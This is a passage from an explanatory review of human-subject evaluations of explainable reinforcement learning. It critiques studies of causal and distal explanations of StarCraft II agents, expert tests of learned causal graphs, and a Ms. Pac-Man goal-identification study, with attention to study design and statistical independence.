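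Hoffman and colleagues also wrote the satisfaction questionnaire that Madumal and his co-authors used. People rate statements such as "this explanation seems complete" on a five-point scale. The scores measure how well people feel they understand, and people often overestimate their understanding of complicated systems. The questionnaire has had only a small test of whether it separates good explanations from bad ones. Eight volunteers gave explanations written to be good an average score of 42.75 and deliberately poor ones 30.00. The difference was large but not statistically significant at the usual level.

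A third measure is trust, such as whether a person considers the agent reliable. A good explanation of a weak agent should make people trust the agent less, so higher trust isn't always an improvement.

### Do people explain actions by later actions?

Before designing the distal method, Madumal and colleagues asked 30 people to explain what StarCraft II agents were doing. Participants first watched agents play and were given either a plain description of the behaviour, an explanation based on states and actions, or a causal explanation from an action influence model. They then watched new behaviour, predicted the agent's next action and wrote an explanation. Each participant completed eight rounds, which produced 240 explanations in total.

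The researchers sorted the content of these explanations under nine codes developed from the texts. The agent's actions and the features of the game came up most often. The third most frequent code was "temporal", for references to what the agent would do in future. For example, one participant wrote that the AI would want barracks "so that it can then train soldiers", which is an opportunity chain in ordinary language.

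However, the code covers more than opportunity chains. The three invented explanations below all refer to a future action, but only the last describes one action making another possible.

| Explanation (invented) | Future action? | Enabling relation? |
|---|---|---|
| "It will attack soon." | Yes | No |
| "It will train marines and then attack." | Yes | Not stated |
| "It needs barracks so that it can train marines." | Yes | Yes |

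Madumal and colleagues conclude that people use opportunity chains frequently, but they would need to count explanations of the third kind to support that. Their introduction also says that the explanations "predominantly" referred to a future action that depended on the present one. Ranking third among nine codes is not enough to establish this.

The order of the tasks is another problem. People who have just predicted that the agent will train marines, and are then asked why, have to explain a future action. If they answer "it will train marines because it has barracks", they mention the future only because the question was about it. A better test would show a completed action and ask why the agent took it, without asking for a prediction.

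Causal language also appeared among people who had received only descriptions or state-action explanations, so it is less likely that participants were just copying the explanations they had seen. The study is reasonable evidence that people find it natural to mention later actions when they talk about an agent, but it doesn't test whether hearing about later actions helps them.

### 120 people and the action influence model

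The study of action influence models compared four groups of 30 people, recruited through Amazon's crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk. One group watched the agent without explanations. Another received "relevant variable" explanations, in which people are told that an action is likely to increase a certain variable. The other two received explanations from the action influence model, one group in the ordinary form and the other in a detailed form that broke actions into smaller steps.

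Participants first learned to recognise the agent's actions. They then watched five 15-second clips and could ask "why?" or "why not?" about any action, as often as they liked. Each answer combined text with a drawing of the relevant part of the causal graph. Participants then watched eight new clips and predicted the agent's next action in each. A correct prediction earned 2 points, "I don't know" earned 1, and a wrong prediction earned 0, for a maximum score of 16.

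| Explanation | Average score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Action influence model | 10.90 |
| Detailed action influence model | 10.20 |
| Relevant variables | 8.97 |
| None | 8.53 |

Participants rarely answered "I don't know", although doing so every time would have scored 8. When Madumal and colleagues rescored the test without the point for that answer, no average fell by more than 0.1. The scores therefore correspond to about 5.5 correct predictions out of eight with the ordinary model and 4.2 without explanations. The paper's wording suggests that each question offered two actions and "I don't know". If so, guessing between the actions would give four correct answers on average, and the group without explanations did little better.

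Researchers usually judge such a difference by its p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if the explanations had no effect, and call it significant if the p-value is below 0.05. The ordinary model did significantly better than both no explanation (p = 0.006) and relevant variables (p = 0.034). The detailed model did not do significantly better than either of them, but it wasn't significantly worse than the ordinary model, so the study doesn't show that the extra detail did harm.

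Four of the eight clips showed behaviour that participants could predict from a single causal chain they had already seen, with different numbers. The other four required them to combine chains, and people did slightly worse on these. Including them was a good choice, because a person who had only memorised the earlier answers would have struggled.

The arrows in this study's drawings carry action labels, so participants may have learned from them that training marines and attacking come after a depot, even though the text did not mention these actions. This complicates the usual reading of the study as evidence about explanations that name variables and rewards but no later action.

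#### Ratings and trust

People rated explanations from the ordinary model higher than relevant-variable explanations, by about 0.9 points for completeness, 1.0 for sufficient detail and 0.7 for satisfaction, all significant differences. Compared with no explanation, only the rating for sufficient detail improved significantly. People did not report understanding the agent significantly better in either comparison, although their predictions had improved.

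Trust did not change significantly on any of the four questions, which asked whether the agent inspired confidence and was predictable, reliable and safe. Madumal and colleagues suggest that trust may need longer interaction to develop, or that their agent "is simply not a trustworthy Starcraft II player". If the second explanation is right, the result is a good one, because people should not trust such an agent more. To test that explanation, the researchers would have had to compare each person's trust with how well the agent performed.

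### 90 people and the distal explanation

The study of distal explanations used three scenarios. In the adversarial scenario, the agent plays the familiar game against an enemy base. In the rescue scenario, the agent must find a missing unit and fly it home while avoiding or destroying enemies. In the collaborative scenario, the agent and the participant control separate parts of a map. Together they must build a series of structures that leads to an "elite" unit, which the participant then transports to a base.

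Every participant went through all three scenarios (adversarial, rescue and collaborative), one with no explanations, one with causal explanations from the action influence model and one with distal explanations. The pairings varied between participants, and thirty people saw each combination of scenario and explanation type. Participants watched four clips about ten seconds long, asked questions and rated the answers. They then watched four new clips and, for each, chose between three actions and "I don't know".

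This gives 120 answers for every combination. The table shows the number of correct answers, the published proportions, and the p-value for the difference between distal and causal explanations.

| Scenario | No explanation | Causal | Distal | Distal against causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 46 (0.38) | 64 (0.53) | 72 (0.60) | p = 0.297 |
| Rescue | 75 (0.62) | 86 (0.71) | 97 (0.80) | p = 0.095 |
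| Collaborative | 56 (0.46) | 61 (0.50) | 98 (0.81) | p < 0.001 |

Distal explanations did significantly better than no explanation in all three scenarios, but significantly better than causal explanations only in the collaborative one. They also did better than causal explanations in the other two scenarios, but those differences could be due to chance.

(Two of the published counts are incomplete. The answers without explanation in the collaborative scenario add up to 112, and those with causal explanations in the adversarial scenario to 116. The proportions still divide by 120. Neither gap affects the large difference between distal and causal explanations in the collaborative scenario.)

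Participants probably scored high on the rescue task without any explanation because most people can use common sense to guess what a rescuer will do next. Madumal and colleagues mention this as a limitation. The high score leaves less room for an explanation to help.

#### "What would you do next?"

In the first two scenarios, participants predicted what the agent would do next. In the collaborative scenario, they answered "What would you do next?", and the correct answer was the action that best supported the agent. Distal explanations clearly beat causal ones only in the collaborative scenario, which was also the only one where participants did not have to predict the agent's action.

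The two questions require different knowledge. Suppose the agent is building a workshop so that it can later produce an elite unit, which also needs a power station on the participant's side. A person who knows these requirements can choose the power station without knowing how the agent makes decisions. The distal explanation mentions the elite unit, which points towards the missing building. A causal explanation mentions quantities that the workshop affects, and may leave the person unsure what to do about them. This would explain why causal explanations were hardly better than no explanation in this scenario.

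The benefit would still be real, since a teammate who knows what the agent is preparing for can help, but it would come from learning how the task works. To separate this from understanding the agent, the study could have given another group a list of what each structure requires and no explanation of the agent. If that group also answered about 80% of the questions correctly, the distal explanations would have helped mainly by teaching people how to build the structures.

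An explanation can also come too close to stating the answer. In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers point out that a test of next-action prediction can't use explanations that name the next action, because a person could then answer without understanding. A distal explanation names a later action, and in a short building sequence the later action in one clip may be the next action in another. The test clips were new, so participants couldn't copy an answer directly, but they could still remember that one structure comes after another.

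In the adversarial scenario, "the optimal number 18" is a similar shortcut. Anyone who remembers the number can predict that the agent will train marines below 18 and attack above it, even without understanding that one action was supposed to enable the other.

#### Two changes at once

Unlike the causal explanations, the distal ones named a later action and took their values from the new decision tree instead of the old structural equations. Testing these two changes separately would require four groups.

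| | Without a later action | With a later action |
|---|---|---|
| Values from the structural equations | Causal explanation (tested) | Not tested |
| Values from the decision tree | Not tested | Distal explanation (tested) |

The study did not test the later action and the tree separately, so the whole gain in the collaborative scenario could come from either one or from both together. The task gives some reason to credit the later action, since people had to choose something that would help the agent continue.

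 The 2020 design can't confirm this.

Even if mentioning the later action had a separate effect, that would not show that enabling matters. "It is training a marine to enable an attack" also tells people that an attack is coming, which might be enough to help them predict the agent. Another group could hear "it is training a marine and will attack later". If that group did equally well, being told that one action enables the other would not have improved people's predictions.

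#### Four answers from one person

The p-values in the table come from a calculation that treats all 120 answers as independent. But each person gave four of them, and someone who understood the scenario would tend to get several right. If the correlation between two answers from the same person is ρ, then 120 answers carry about as much information as

120 / (1 + 3ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0 this is 120, and with ρ = 1 it is 30, the number of people. The test statistic shrinks by the same factor, and it has to stay above 3.84 for the result to be significant.

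The statistic for distal against causal explanations in the collaborative scenario is 25.5. In the worst case it would be about 6.4, which would still be significant. The advantage of causal explanations over none in the adversarial scenario is less certain, because its statistic is 5.4 and a correlation of about 0.14 would make it non-significant.

Madumal and colleagues also report t-tests, which appear to use one score per person and so avoid the problem. These agree with the main results that distal explanations did better than no explanation in every scenario, and better than causal explanations only in the collaborative one (p < 0.001). But the advantage of causal explanations over no explanation in the adversarial scenario is no longer significant (p = 0.056). The printed values fit a test on 30 matched pairs, which is odd because different people saw the different explanations in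 each scenario. Pairing unrelated people at random makes a test slightly less sensitive, but it doesn't create false differences.

#### Ratings

In the collaborative scenario, 40% to 42% of participants' ratings for distal explanations were the top mark, compared with 18% to 23% for causal explanations, and participants rated distal explanations significantly better on all four questions. In the adversarial scenario, they rated distal explanations significantly better only for sufficient detail. In the rescue scenario, causal explanations received slightly more top marks on three of the four questions, although people given distal explanations made more correct predictions.

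Participants rated the explanations before they took the prediction test, so they weren't reacting to their scores. Madumal and colleagues suggest that people give a higher rating when they feel they understand the agent better. The paper does not explain why distal explanations helped so much more in the collaborative task.

### Eight experts and a causal graph

The participants in the 90-person study had little experience of StarCraft II, with an average self-rating of 1.47 out of 5. Zhang and colleagues instead tested their learned causal graphs, CausalXRL, on eight experts in real-time strategy games, who had each played for more than seven years.

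Each expert answered questions about MicroRTS under two conditions. In one, they could see the causal graph for the present moment. In the other, they had no graph but could look back at earlier states and inspect Shapley values. The experts got eight of eight answers right with the graph and four of eight without it.

One of the questions resembles an opportunity chain more than anything in the StarCraft II studies does. It asked how the agent would respond to an enemy building Heavy units, and most of the options were two-step plans, such as building barracks and then Ranged units. An expert who chose correctly had identified both the enabling action and the later action.

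Another question was which friendly unit would be affected first if the enemy built more Heavy units. Someone with the graph could look for an arrow from the enemy's Heavy units, so the graph may have nearly shown the answer. If so, the test is useful evidence that experts could read the graph, but not that they understood the agent.

The numbers are also very small. Assuming each expert answered one question under each condition, four succeeded only with the graph and none only without it. If the two conditions were equally helpful, a split this one-sided would still occur one time in eight. Zhang and colleagues describe the results as exploratory.

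The experts rated the local graphs at 4.4 to 4.6 out of 5 for understanding, satisfaction and sufficient detail, and at 4.0 to 4.8 on three questions about trust. The questionnaire covered only the causal graphs, so the Shapley values have no ratings for comparison.

### Guessing the agent's goal

Predicting the next action may be the wrong test for an explanation about the more distant future. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) asked people to identify an agent's goal. They trained four agents to play Ms. Pac-Man with different rewards, so the correct answers were known. One agent ate dots, another ate energy pills and ghosts, a third tried to survive, and the fourth tried to lose a life as quickly as possible.

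One hundred people saw four kinds of explanation and answered four questions about each. Two concerned the future: a video of what the agent did after a similar moment in training, and a summary of the rewards it expected over the next 40 steps. The other two, a saliency map and a description of the action in words, concerned only the next action. Random guessing would get 25% of the answers right.

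| Explanation | Correct goal | Ease of identifying the goal (1–5) | Understanding (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video from a similar moment | 53.0% | 3.23 | 3.56 |
| Summary of expected rewards | 34.9% | 2.61 | 3.01 |
| Description of the next action | 28.7% | 3.06 | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 2.72 | 3.23 |

The two explanations that show the future came first and second. This is encouraging for distal explanations, but the evidence is weaker than the ranking suggests because the summary of rewards did well mainly on the agent that tried to lose a life. With the summary, people were right about that agent 50.5% of the time, compared with an average of about 30% for the other three goals. It was the only agent with negative rewards, so people could identify it by the minus sign.

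People who watched the video did better than chance for every goal, but the video differed from the other explanations in format as well as subject. It showed the agent playing, while the others used text or still images. People might recognise an agent that hunts ghosts just as easily from a video of its past as from one of its likely future. It would help to compare the video with a written account of the same events, which would be closer to a distal explanation.

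The study also didn't include a distal explanation in the 2020 form. The published template ends with the agent's goal, which would give away the answer. A fair version would have to leave out the goal and name only the later action, for example that Ms. Pac-Man is heading for an energy pill so she can eat a ghost. Even this might reveal too much if only one of the four agents hunted ghosts.

#### Feeling sure and being right

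The ratings in the table are a poor guide to accuracy. People said they understood the description of the next action almost as well as the video, although they answered correctly about half as often with it. Only 20.8% of their "very confident" answers based on that description were correct, which is below chance. With the video, accuracy generally rose with confidence and reached 60.3% among the "very confident" answers.

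Towers and colleagues report that two earlier studies found the same combination of poor performance and high confidence. In one, people chose the better of two agents after seeing summaries of the agents' behaviour and expected rewards. In the other, which tested generated counterfactual screens, people had to identify the rewards that mattered most to an agent. This matters for distal explanations because their form, "it did this so that it could do that", is familiar and satisfying. *XRL-Bench* (2024) warns that relying heavily on human ratings may favour persuasive explanations, since people tend to prefer simple ones. It therefore uses only tests that need no people, such as whether an explanation matches the model, but those can't show whether explanations help anyone.

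### Tests that suit a distal explanation

Gyevnar and Towers want researchers to measure whether an explanation changes what people can do. Besides predicting the agent's actions and goals, participants could identify a change to the state that would alter its choice, or work with it on a task. Researchers could then count how much work was completed and how often the participant and agent got in each other's way. Gyevnar and Towers also recommend including a group that receives no explanation, or only a description of the agent's next action. The StarCraft II studies had such a group. In the Ms. Pac-Man study, every group received an explanation, and one of the four explanations was a description of the agent's next action.

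People who do well on a quiz about an agent may not work well with it in a team. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski et al., 2025) cites an argument by Buçinca and colleagues that neither ratings nor tests of people's mental models are good predictors of how well a person and an AI system work together. The collaborative scenario comes closest to a team test, but participants chose actions in response to recorded clips. Letting them play with the agent would show whether those choices led to more elite units.

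It would also help to score the reason in a distal explanation separately from the action. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) scores explanations this way. In its example, a rescue robot moves south to get closer to a room with rubble in it. An explanation with the correct move but an unexplored room as the goal gets credit for the action but not for the intent.

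In StarCraft II, this scheme would distinguish a person who expects a depot because the agent needs room for marines from one who expects it because depots have come up often. Madumal and colleagues required participants to write a reason for each prediction, and used the answers to exclude people who wrote gibberish or only a word or two. Scoring the same answers on whether they named the later action, and whether that action really depended on the present one, would have tested the distal part of the explanation directly.
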